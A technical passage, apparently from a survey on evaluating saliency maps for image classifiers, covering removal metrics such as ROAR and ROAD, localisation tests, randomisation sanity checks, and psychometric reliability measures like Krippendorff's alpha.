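Retraining changes the result on the artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. The dataset has 16 features, and only four depend on the label. When the other 12 were removed first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the four informative features began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues present the result with retraining as the correct one. But their formula also adds a shared noise term to the features, and a least-squares model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to subtract that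 noise from the other four. A ranking that puts those 12 first is therefore wrong about which features depend on the label, but it may partly reflect which features the model uses.

ROAR also seems to favor smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10 and suggested that Grad-CAM's slight lead over the paper's own method was due to its smoother maps. Smoothing the maps from the paper's method closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) argues more generally that processing a finished map without consulting the model or the data often improves its ROAR score, even though this can't add any information about the model. The paper also found that blurrier masks were consistently associated with better scores on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200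 (birds).

A likely reason is that scattered removal leaves neighbouring pixels from which a retrained network can recover the missing ones, while a blurry map removes whole regions. This could also partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image.

### Information in the shape of the mask

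A retrained network may learn from the holes themselves. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this using mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask marking the removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

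The left side is the class information available to the retrained network, which limits the accuracy it can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third is the part of the mask's class information that the filled image does not reveal.

Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of the image, both equally likely, and the pixels a good map marks as important are exactly the object. Once they are removed, the remaining pixels carry no class information, but the position of the hole carries one bit. If the hole is visible, the filled image reveals everything about the mask, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A retrained network can then reach perfect accuracy without the object, which makes the map look useless. If the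 fill hides the hole completely, the sum is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be.

To measure how much the masks reveal about the class in real images, Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 pictures from the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for full images. A second small network learned to detect which pixels had been filled with the mean color, and made almost no errors.

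Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each neighbour that shares a side and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Adjacent missing pixels depend on each other's values, so the program solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages. Rong and colleagues compared eight saliency methods using this fill and the mean colour, with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlations between the resulting rankings of the methods.

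| Rankings compared | Mean fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the order, so the resulting metric, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), skips it and runs the altered images through the original network. Evaluating one saliency method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

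Leakage may not explain all of this improvement. With mean fill, MoRF and LeRF disagreed completely even without retraining, when the network couldn't have learned what the masks' shapes mean. The network's reaction to off-distribution images is a more likely cause of that disagreement, unless the network already recognizes a cat-shaped hole as a cat. The higher agreement also doesn't prove that ROAD ranks the methods correctly, since a bias that affects both orders would also make them agree. Song and colleagues found the association with blurriness in ROAD too. Imputation could plausibly explain this, because the correlation between pixels that share a side is 0.89 on CIFAR-10, which makes an isolated missing pixel easy to reconstruct.

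### Vision transformers can leave patches out

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its layers can process any number of tokens, so an evaluator can remove a patch by dropping its token instead of choosing a fill value for its pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports that this substantially reduces the bias that fill values introduce and makes debugging more reliable.

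Dropping the removed patches' tokens from a transformer's input keeps the original network and leaves no colored hole in the image. But a transformer trained only on complete images has not necessarily learned to handle half the usual number of tokens, so the input may still be off-distribution. The positions of the remaining tokens also reveal the shape of the hole, so retraining the network on such inputs could bring back the leak that Rong and colleagues describe. The method can't test differences within a patch, and it doesn't work for an ordinary convolutional network, which needs a complete grid of pixels.

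### Fine-tuning one network for all the methods

Hesse and colleagues also train on altered images, but they choose the alterations independently of the saliency maps. They fine-tune a trained network on ImageNet for 30 epochs, setting one randomly chosen patch to zero in half of the images. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position carries no information about the class. They then evaluate every saliency method on the same fine-tuned network, whereas ROAR uses different networks for different methods.

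The in-domain single-deletion score resembles single-pixel correlation but uses patches instead of single pixels. The evaluator divides the image into 16 patches and sums the saliency map's values in each. The evaluator then deletes one patch at a time, records the drop in the class logit, and computes the rank correlation between these drops and the patch sums. A saliency method's score is the average correlation over the images.

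Fine-tuning barely changed a ResNet-50's accuracy on normal images, which went from 76.12% to 76.92%. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the patch whose removal did the most damage in each image, accuracy was 41.94% before fine-tuning and 53.97% afterwards, so the drop shrank from 34 points to 23. Part of this difference was presumably a reaction to the artefact, but the network may also have learned to rely on other patches when one is missing, which would make it a different model to explain.

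To check how far the network had changed, they compared the probabilities it gave to the target class before and after fine-tuning. The average difference was 0.049, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, an older convolutional network. The Grad-CAM maps also differed much less before and after fine-tuning than between the two architectures. These results are reassuring, but the difference between two architectures is a lenient standard. A stricter control would be the same ResNet-50 after 30 more epochs on unaltered images. The mismatch disappears if the fine-tuned network is the one deployed, since the maps then explain the network in use.

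The choice of fill value mattered little after this training. When the network was fine-tuned on each fill in turn, the rankings of saliency methods with zeros correlated at 0.99 with those for random values and 0.96 with those for blur. However, fine-tuning changed the order of the methods. Grad-CAM and its relatives did best in the same test without fine-tuning, and integrated gradients did best with it, although the two rankings still had a correlation of 0.89.

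Even the best general-purpose method scored only 0.25 on the ResNet-50. Higher scores are possible on this test, since BagNet-33, a network built to classify images from small local features, reached 0.797 with its own maps. The metric deletes only one patch at a time, which keeps the image close to the original but misses interactions between patches. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so using smaller patches isn't an easy way to get more detail.

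Hesse and colleagues also found that the distance between the explained image and the altered one affects which maps score best. In incremental deletion, maps that ignore the sign of the relevance scored better than maps that keep it. When they recomputed the map after each deletion, so that it always described an image close to the one being tested, three methods that keep the sign scored highest. The better scores of unsigned maps may therefore come from applying one map to images that are far from the one it was made for.

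*F-Fidelity* (2024), short for fine-tuned fidelity, also trains the network on random masks that don't depend on the maps, and limits how much of an image the evaluator removes. To test whether the metric ranks maps correctly, the paper adds increasing amounts of random noise to one saliency method's output. Noisier maps should be less faithful, so the correct order is known without a true map. *F-Fidelity* recovered this order more consistently than earlier metrics on images, time series and text.

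This evidence is useful, but it covers only one kind of fault. The order is correct only if the undisturbed maps contain real information about the model, since adding noise to a worthless map can't make it much worse. A metric that gives smoother maps higher scores could also produce the correct order, because random disturbance makes a map less smooth. The experiment doesn't show whether *F-Fidelity* would correctly rank a blurry map and a sharp one from different methods.

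### The same score by a different route

ROAD, token dropping, and the combination of MoRF and LeRF all test the user's original network. ROAR tests newly trained networks, while in-domain deletion and *F-Fidelity* test a fine-tuned version of the original. But even the original network can classify an altered image correctly for reasons unrelated to its prediction for the complete image. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting.

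Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) is a saliency method that directly maximizes the insertion score. It searches for a series of nested masks, each keeping a larger share of the image than the last, and adjusts each mask by gradient steps to raise the class logit. The saliency map is the average of these masks. On both convolutional networks and both datasets in the main comparison, EQO's maps had the highest insertion score of all the methods, but they consisted of scattered fragments.

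Zhang and McMillan tested whether the network was still using the same internal features by switching off channels in its last feature block. For each complete image, they switched off channels one by one, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability fell below half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off. The ratio of the new insertion score to the old one is ρ. A value near 1 means the insertion score hardly depends on the features behind the original prediction. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

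| Saliency method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's insertion score, so the low values of ρ for Grad-CAM and RISE depend on which channels are missing. In another test, the same kind of optimization made the ResNet-50 classify an all-black image as the requested class for 97.1% of the targets. An all-black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimization had created it through the masks. ClipGrad, the proposed remedy, blocks any optimization step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the complete image. It reduced the success rate on black images to 0.1%, but also removed most of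 the gain in insertion.

Some other evidence is less clear. Zhang and McMillan also compared the internal activations during insertion with those for the complete image. By squared error, EQO's activations were much further from the complete image's than those of the other methods. By cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of the activations, integrated gradients was further away than EQO on both convolutional networks. On DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, they masked patch tokens instead of channels. The ratio for EQO (0.453) was slightly lower than for two ordinary methods (0.467 and 0.462), although the problem still appeared in the black-image test.

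EQO was built to exploit insertion, and the results for Grad-CAM and RISE provide no evidence that ordinary maps reroute the network to the same extent. EQO also has the worst of the four deletion scores in the table, which would have raised suspicion. The risk is greater for saliency methods that optimize a removal metric directly, or that developers tune until the metric improves. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated the exploit with black, blurred and solid-color fills. They suggest that ROAD's imputation may limit it, but did not test this.

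## What can be measured without removing pixels?

Some metrics don't remove pixels, so they avoid the problem with fill values. They test whether a map's high values fall in the right place, whether the map stays the same when the image barely changes, or whether it changes when the network does. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists plausibility, fidelity and continuity (another name for stability) as separate qualities, so a good score on one of these tests doesn't necessarily mean that a map is faithful.

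### Pointing at the object

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The evaluator chooses a class that appears in the image, produces the map for that class and finds the pixel with the highest value. If the pixel lies on an object of that class, or within 15 pixels of one, it counts as a hit. Each class's score is its share of hits, and the final score averages these over classes.

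The pointing game assumes that the most relevant pixel lies on the object. Photographers tend to put objects in the middle, so a control that always points at the center scores 69.5% on VOC07, a standard set of annotated photographs. LRP scored lower, at 68.1%, on one of the two networks it was tested on. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results for a difficult subset, in which the objects cover less than a quarter of the image and another class is present.

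In a stricter test, the evaluator keeps the pixels whose saliency is above a threshold, draws the tightest box around them, and compares it with the annotated box by dividing the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. A result below 0.5 counts as an error. The table gives the results of both tests for GoogleNet, a convolutional network. Excitation backprop, the paper's own method, passes the class score backward through positive weights only, and its contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class".

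| Map | Pointing game, all images | Pointing game, difficult images | Box error on ImageNet (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center of the image | 69.5% | 42.6% | – |
| Gradient | 79.3% | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| LRP | 72.8% | 50.2% | 57.8% |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3% | 60.4% | 38.7% |
| Contrastive version | 85.1% | 72.3% | 57.0% |

The contrastive maps score best on the pointing game and nearly worst on matching boxes. Zhang and colleagues explain that these maps usually highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, whereas the box test favors maps that cover the whole object, even if the classifier uses only part of it.

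Both tests penalise a faithful map when the model relies on the background. Zhang and colleagues show a map for a sink that focused on the faucet. They count it as a failure and attribute it to faucets and sinks often appearing together. But if the network had learned to treat faucets as evidence of sinks, the map correctly showed what the network used.

In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) compared the pointing game with removal metrics on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For each of six saliency methods on a ResNet-50, the correlation between hitting the object and the insertion or deletion score was between −0.15 and 0.09. They conclude that good localisation doesn't imply a good explanation. The conclusion is sound, but the correlations are weak support for it. Five of the six methods hit the object in more than 80% of the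 images, which leaves little variation in hits to correlate with the other scores. A low correlation also doesn't show which metric is at fault.

They also blurred the integrated gradients maps. Average Drop improved from 97% to 59%, while the pointing-game score barely changed, from 82.4% to 83.3%. Vandersmissen and Oramas see this as further evidence that the pointing game is unsuitable. The result could equally support the game, since blurring adds no information about the model. A more obvious weakness is that the game uses only one pixel. LRP scored 86% on VGG-16 but 22% on the ResNet-50, where several of its maps had strong noise at the image's edges.

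Researchers still use object masks, though some interpret the results carefully. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure "coherence", or agreement with human annotation, and scores faithfulness separately.

### Mosaics

A mosaic removes the need to outline objects. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from a target class and two from other classes, and produce the map for the target class. Their Focus score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the target tiles:

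Focus = (R1 + R2) / (R1 + R2 + R3 + R4),

where R1 and R2 are the sums of positive relevance on the two target tiles, and R3 and R4 the sums on the others. A map unrelated to the class scores 0.5 on average. Background inside a target tile counts as correct, so Focus doesn't penalise a map for highlighting the litter box beside a cat.

Each tile is an unaltered photograph at the size the network was trained on. Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that only the borders between tiles are off-distribution. This is true of the early layers, but the last layers combine evidence from four scenes, which they never did in training.

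The table shows average Focus scores for a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50.

| Saliency method | Dogs vs. Cats | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.97 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 |

To check the metric, they replaced all the weights of a VGG-16 with random values, and Grad-CAM's average Focus fell from 0.94 to 0.49. Scores were also higher when the two target tiles were next to each other, possibly because relevance spills over the borders, so they place the tiles at random.

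Focus depends on the assumption that evidence for a class appears mainly in photographs of that class. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, the Grad-CAM map for "peacock" highlighted the round scale on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespot on a peacock's feather, and Focus was only 0.49. Another mosaic of the same two classes scored 0.82. Arias-Duart and colleagues use such cases to find biases in the model. To do this, they have to assume that the map is faithful, so the same low score can't also count against the saliency method.

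Integrated gradients may also score low because Focus sets negative relevance to zero before summing. Suppose the target tiles have totals of +15 and −5, and the other tiles have +10 and −10. All of the net relevance is on the target tiles, but Focus is 15/25, or 0.6. A map in which positive and negative values alternate from pixel to pixel will therefore score near chance even if the net total for each tile is correct. Fresz and colleagues have since added metrics that also use the negative values.

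Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out a further problem with such comparisons, which is that Grad-CAM usually explains only the end of the network, while integrated gradients explains all of it. When they applied the methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them essentially vanished. They also found that smoothing significantly improved the localisation of some methods' maps, as we would expect if neighbouring positive and negative values cancel.

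### Tiles that cannot affect the score

The Grid Pointing Game, an earlier test, also measures the share of positive relevance on the correct tile, but uses a different class for each tile. A uniform map scores 0.25 on a two-by-two grid. Evaluators include only photographs that the network classifies with high confidence (at least 0.99 in the experiments by Rao and colleagues), hoping that each tile contains little evidence for the other classes. This assumption can fail for similar classes. In an example from Rao and colleagues with two breeds of dog, features of one dog influence the score for the other, so a map that highlights both may be faithful.

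The DiFull test, first presented in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), changes the network so that each class score can depend on only one tile of the input. Each tile goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final part of the network that turns features into class scores. If the saliency map for one head's score assigns relevance to any other tile, that relevance is certainly wrong.

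Rao and colleagues also put images of the same class, such as butterflies, in two opposite corners of the grid. Only one of the images can affect the score being explained, but a method that highlights everything resembling a butterfly will mark both. Grad-CAM did this in one of their examples, because it applies each channel's weight to the whole grid, including where the gradient is zero.

DiFull provides ground truth without human annotation, but only about which tiles can't affect the output, so random values confined to the correct tile would get a perfect score. The test also uses a rebuilt network, so a method that succeeds there may not succeed on the original. DiPart is a compromise that keeps separate heads but processes the whole grid together. It's closer to an ordinary network, but features near a border can again reflect the neighbouring tile.

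### Stability

If adding faint noise to a photograph leaves the label unchanged but produces a completely different saliency map, people will reasonably distrust the map. Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues defined alongside infidelity, measures the largest change in the map φ within a small distance r of the image:

SENS = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

A lower score is better because it means the saliency map changes less when the image changes slightly. Evaluators can't test every nearby image, so they sample some and take the largest change in the map, which may understate the true maximum. Related scores divide the change in the map by the change in the image.

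Metrics such as max-sensitivity assume that two similar images should have nearly the same map. A method that ignores both the image and the model and always returns the same map therefore has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score.

The size of a map's values also affects its measured stability. Suppose pixel 2 of the four-pixel classifier falls from 1 to 0.9. Map A changes from (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.36, 0.36, 0.1), a distance of 0.057. Map B changes by half as much because it splits the joint term between two pixels, yet both maps still describe the model exactly. Dividing all of a method's values by ten would make it measure as ten times as stable, unless the evaluator rescales the maps first.

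A faithful map also has to change abruptly when the model switches to different evidence. Consider a classifier that returns the value of pixel 1 if pixel 3 is above 0.5, and the value of pixel 2 otherwise. If pixels 1 and 2 are both 1, the score is always 1. But when pixel 3 drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the correct map of how much the score falls when each pixel is removed jumps from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Max-sensitivity would penalise the map for this jump, even though the classifier has in fact switched from pixel 1 to pixel 2.

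Arrighi and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say that a different map is desirable if the output changes appreciably. The output in this example does not change at all, so comparing only images with the same output would not solve the problem.

Their experiments also suggest that stability depends on the network. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, with either the usual classification objective or contrastive objectives, which train the network to represent images of the same class similarly. The same methods from the Grad-CAM family tended to produce more stable maps for the contrastive networks.

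### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the image and changed the network. Training stores what a network has learned in its weights, so a map that explains the learned behavior should change if random values replace them. Their model-parameter randomisation test has four steps:

1. Produce a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values and produce the map again.
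3. Continue down the network, producing a new map at each stage, until all the weights are random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. They measured similarity by rank correlation, with and without the sign of the relevance, and by two measures of visual structure. The networks included Inception v3 (another convolutional network), trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

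Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. The maps from these two guided methods also looked the most like an edge detector's output.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. In the Inception v3 maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values remained high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone looking at the maps could easily miss the difference.

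"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests whether maps depend on what the labels mean. A network trained on shuffled labels memorised more than 95% of them but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, and maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still clearly showed the outline of the input.

### Objections to the test

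The image itself can make a saliency map stay the same when a random network replaces the trained one, even if the saliency method is correct. For example, if a handwritten digit has a black background, filling a single background pixel with black changes nothing. The correct map of single-pixel removals is therefore zero outside the digit for both networks, so the two maps share the digit's outline.

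Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that sanity-check results depend on the data. They made images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test, so the earlier result doesn't show that guided backpropagation ignores the model in general.

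Randomising layers from the top down creates another difficulty. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) summarises the argument from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still extract the same features, and their strong responses can still dominate the output. Networks such as ResNets also have connections that carry features past the randomised layers. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its original pattern, which the test would wrongly count against the method.

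Binder and colleagues also object to the similarity measures because unrelated noise lowers them. For example, a map of random values, redrawn each time, will have a correlation of about zero with its earlier version, which is the best possible result. Gradient maps are often noisy, so part of their apparent sensitivity may come from noise. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, suggest that random weights make this worse by making the network's function less smooth.

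### The revised tests

Hedström and colleagues propose two revisions of the original test, which they abbreviate as MPRT. One, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before making the comparison, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse after averaging removed some of their noise. But the largest difference in similarity between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18, so this noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

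Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and calculates the entropy, ξ = −Σ pi log pi, where pi is the share of pixels in bin i. If e is the original map and ê the map after full randomisation, the score is

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e).

Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to produce a more disordered map, so a larger increase in entropy is better. Entropy avoids the similarity measures' bias toward noisy maps, but it ignores where the values are in the map. Reversing map B from (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5) leaves the entropy unchanged. A map that moved from one object to another when the network was randomised could therefore score zero.

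The evaluation covered ten saliency methods and a random control on four combinations of network and dataset. Efficient MPRT ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the conclusions of Adebayo and colleagues. No method was best in every setting. The random control scored lower than under the original test, as it should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below it.

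Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistently each version of the test behaved under small and large disturbances. In all 16 settings, at least one revision scored higher than the original, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

### Why passing is only a minimum condition

The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten pass the test as a yes-or-no check. The size of the change isn't a sound basis for ranking the methods, because nobody knows how much a faithful map should change for a given image and network. A larger change may mean that the method is more sensitive to what the network learned, or only that its maps are noisier.

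Passing the randomisation test doesn't show that the relevance is in the right place either. Flipping all of a method's maps left to right doesn't change the rank correlation between maps from the trained and randomised models, because each pair of values stays together. A method that passes would therefore still pass with its maps flipped, even though they would mark the opposite side of each image.

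Researchers still sometimes draw stronger conclusions from the test than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a vision transformer with built-in saliency maps and reports that the maps changed greatly when the model's weights were randomised. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the result supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights.

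## How can a metric be tested for reliability when the truth is unknown?

Psychologists can't observe a person's ability or anxiety directly, so they estimate it from test answers and have no true value to compare the total with. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, therefore judge a test partly by how well its results agree with each other. Tomsett and colleagues applied this approach to saliency metrics because there is no true saliency map to compare a score with either.

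### True scores and error

Classical test theory, which began with Charles Spearman's work in the early 1900s, treats each test result as a sum:

X = T + E.

X is the observed score. T, the true score, is the average the person would get over endless independent repetitions of the test, and E is the error on one occasion. The model assumes that the errors average zero and have no relation to the true scores. The variance of the observed scores in a group of people is then the variance of the true scores plus that of the errors, and reliability is the share that comes from the true scores:

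reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

If the observed scores have a variance of 100 and errors account for 20 of it, the reliability is 0.8.

The true score T can't be measured, but a second version of the test makes it possible to estimate the reliability, Var(T)/Var(X), where X is the observed score. If both versions have the same true scores, and errors that are independent and equally large, the two sets of results have only T in common. Their covariance is then Var(T), and their correlation is Var(T)/Var(X). Agreement between the two versions therefore shows how much of the variation in the results is error.

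The term "true score" is misleading, because T includes any bias that recurs every time. If a mathematics test uses difficult English, someone who reads English poorly will get a low average no matter how many times they take it. Likewise, deletion with a black fill value gives a map no credit for marking black fur, however often the evaluator repeats the measurement.

Reliability also depends on how much the test takers' true scores vary. With an error variance of 20, reliability is 0.8 in a group whose true scores have a variance of 80, but only 0.2 in a group whose true scores have a variance of 5. The test is equally precise in both groups, but people of similar ability are harder to tell apart.

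### Whether the score measures the right thing

Psychologists traditionally divide validity into content, criterion and construct validity. Content validity is how well a test covers its subject, so an arithmetic exam with only addition questions has low content validity. AOPC has limited content validity if the evaluator removes only a small part of the image, because the result then covers only the regions the map ranks highest.

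Criterion validity is how well a test's results match an independent measure, such as later exam grades. The obvious criterion for a saliency metric would be the true map, which is unknown. Researchers can get a partial substitute by building the network themselves, as in the DiFull test.

Construct validity is how well a test's results match what a theory of the trait predicts. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955 for traits with no satisfactory criterion, so it is the most useful form of validity for saliency metrics, which also lack one. For example, adding random noise to an informative map should lower its faithfulness score, and *F-Fidelity* tested this prediction experimentally. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a prediction may fail because the test is at fault, the theory is wrong, or the experiment is badly designed. An unexpected saliency score is ambiguous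 in much the same way.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more specific check in 1959. Different ways of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity). A faithfulness metric would fail this check if it correlated more strongly with the blurriness of maps than with other faithfulness metrics. Song and colleagues found a warning sign of this kind, an association between blurry masks and good ROAR scores.

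Reliability limits validity because random error doesn't correlate with anything else. If Y is a criterion unrelated to the errors, then

Corr(X, Y) = Corr(T, Y) · √reliability.

A correlation can't exceed 1, so a test with a reliability of 0.25 can't correlate above 0.5 with any such criterion. Tomsett and colleagues state a stricter rule, that a valid metric must be reliable. Under the formula, the maximum correlation falls gradually as reliability falls, so a measure with low reliability can still carry some information.

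A metric can be reliable without being valid. For example, a metric that ranked saliency methods alphabetically by name would give the same ranking for every image, but it would be useless. Passing a reliability test is therefore only weak evidence for a metric, though failing one can count against it.

### The network as the person tested

Tomsett and colleagues compare the network to a patient taking a battery of tests. Each saliency method is one test, and each image is a rater, like a psychologist who gives the patient the whole battery. The saliency metric provides the scores. Fresz and colleagues later adopted this analogy, as did Gomez and Mouchère (2023) in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*.

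Inter-rater reliability is then the degree to which the metric ranks the saliency methods in the same order on different images. Someone who wants to pick one method for future images needs this consistency, because it suggests that the method that has scored best so far will also score best on the next image. Tomsett and colleagues measure inter-rater reliability with Krippendorff's alpha.

Inter-method reliability is the Spearman rank correlation between a metric's scores for two saliency methods across all the images, averaged over the pairs of methods. It is high if the same images get high scores whichever method produced the map. Fresz and colleagues suggest using a metric with high inter-method reliability to find images that are hard to explain.

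One metric can be more reliable than another in one of these two senses and less reliable in the other. In the table, two invented metrics, P and Q, score two saliency methods on three images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric P, method A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Metric P, method B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Metric Q, method A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Metric Q, method B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

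Metric P ranks A above B on every image, so alpha is 1, but A's scores fall as B's rise, so the inter-method correlation is −1. Under metric Q, both methods' scores rise from image to image and the correlation is 1, but Q ranks A above B only on image 2, and alpha is −0.11.

A high inter-method correlation may not be a good sign. If a photograph has all its evidence in one small region, the class score may fall quickly under almost any reasonable order of removal, so every method gets a high AOPC. The correlation then reflects the photograph more than the maps. At the extreme, a metric that ignored the map and returned only the classifier's confidence would have perfect inter-method reliability.

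Tomsett and colleagues use "internal consistency" to mean the correlation between two metrics' scores for the same maps, calculated across images separately for each saliency method. (For AOPC under LeRF, where lower is better, agreement with a metric such as MoRF would appear as a negative correlation.) Psychologists usually apply the term to the questions within a single test. Comparing AOPC under two fill values is a reasonable parallel, since the two versions differ only in a detail. AOPC and single-pixel correlation rest on different assumptions, so comparing them is closer to Campbell and Fiske's check for convergent validity. If they disagree, either may be unreliable, but they may also be measuring different things with little error, as happened with maps A and B of the four-pixel classifier.

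### Repeating the same measurement

Psychologists also measure test-retest reliability by giving the same people the same test twice and comparing the results. Tomsett and colleagues left this out because a deterministic saliency method applied to a fixed network returns the same map every time. With gradients or Grad-CAM, the score is also the same every time if the metric uses a fixed fill value. But LIME, RISE, SmoothGrad and Sensitivity-n involve random draws, so a second run gives a somewhat different score.

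Random fill values have the same effect. Tomsett and colleagues used random colors in half of their experiments and suggest that the added randomness may explain why some metrics had a lower alpha in those experiments. Their single-pixel correlations have a different problem, because they use the same random choice of pixels in every image. If that choice favored one saliency method, it could do so in all the images, and agreement among the images would not reveal the bias.

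Gevaert and colleagues ran a kind of test-retest check. They calculated Sensitivity-n and their segment-based version 100 times on each of 256 images, then divided the variance among repetitions on the same image by the total variance of all the measurements. This "noise fraction" was much larger for Sensitivity-n, especially on datasets of large photographs. One minus the noise fraction corresponds to reliability in the classical sense, with images in place of people. However, a low noise fraction shows only that the metric's scores distinguish images consistently, which is easy if some images score far higher than others. Comparing the noise with the differences between methods on the same image would be more useful for choosing a saliency method.

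### Krippendorff's alpha by hand

Alpha comes from content analysis, where several people independently assign the same texts to categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Do/De,

where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose three images rank three saliency methods as follows.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
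|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

We compute Do by averaging the squared differences between each method's ranks on every pair of images. A ranks first on all three images, so its three differences are 0. B has the same rank on images 1 and 2 and a rank one place away on image 3, so its squared differences are 0, 1 and 1. C's are also 0, 1 and 1. The nine squared differences add up to 4, so Do = 4/9 = 0.444.

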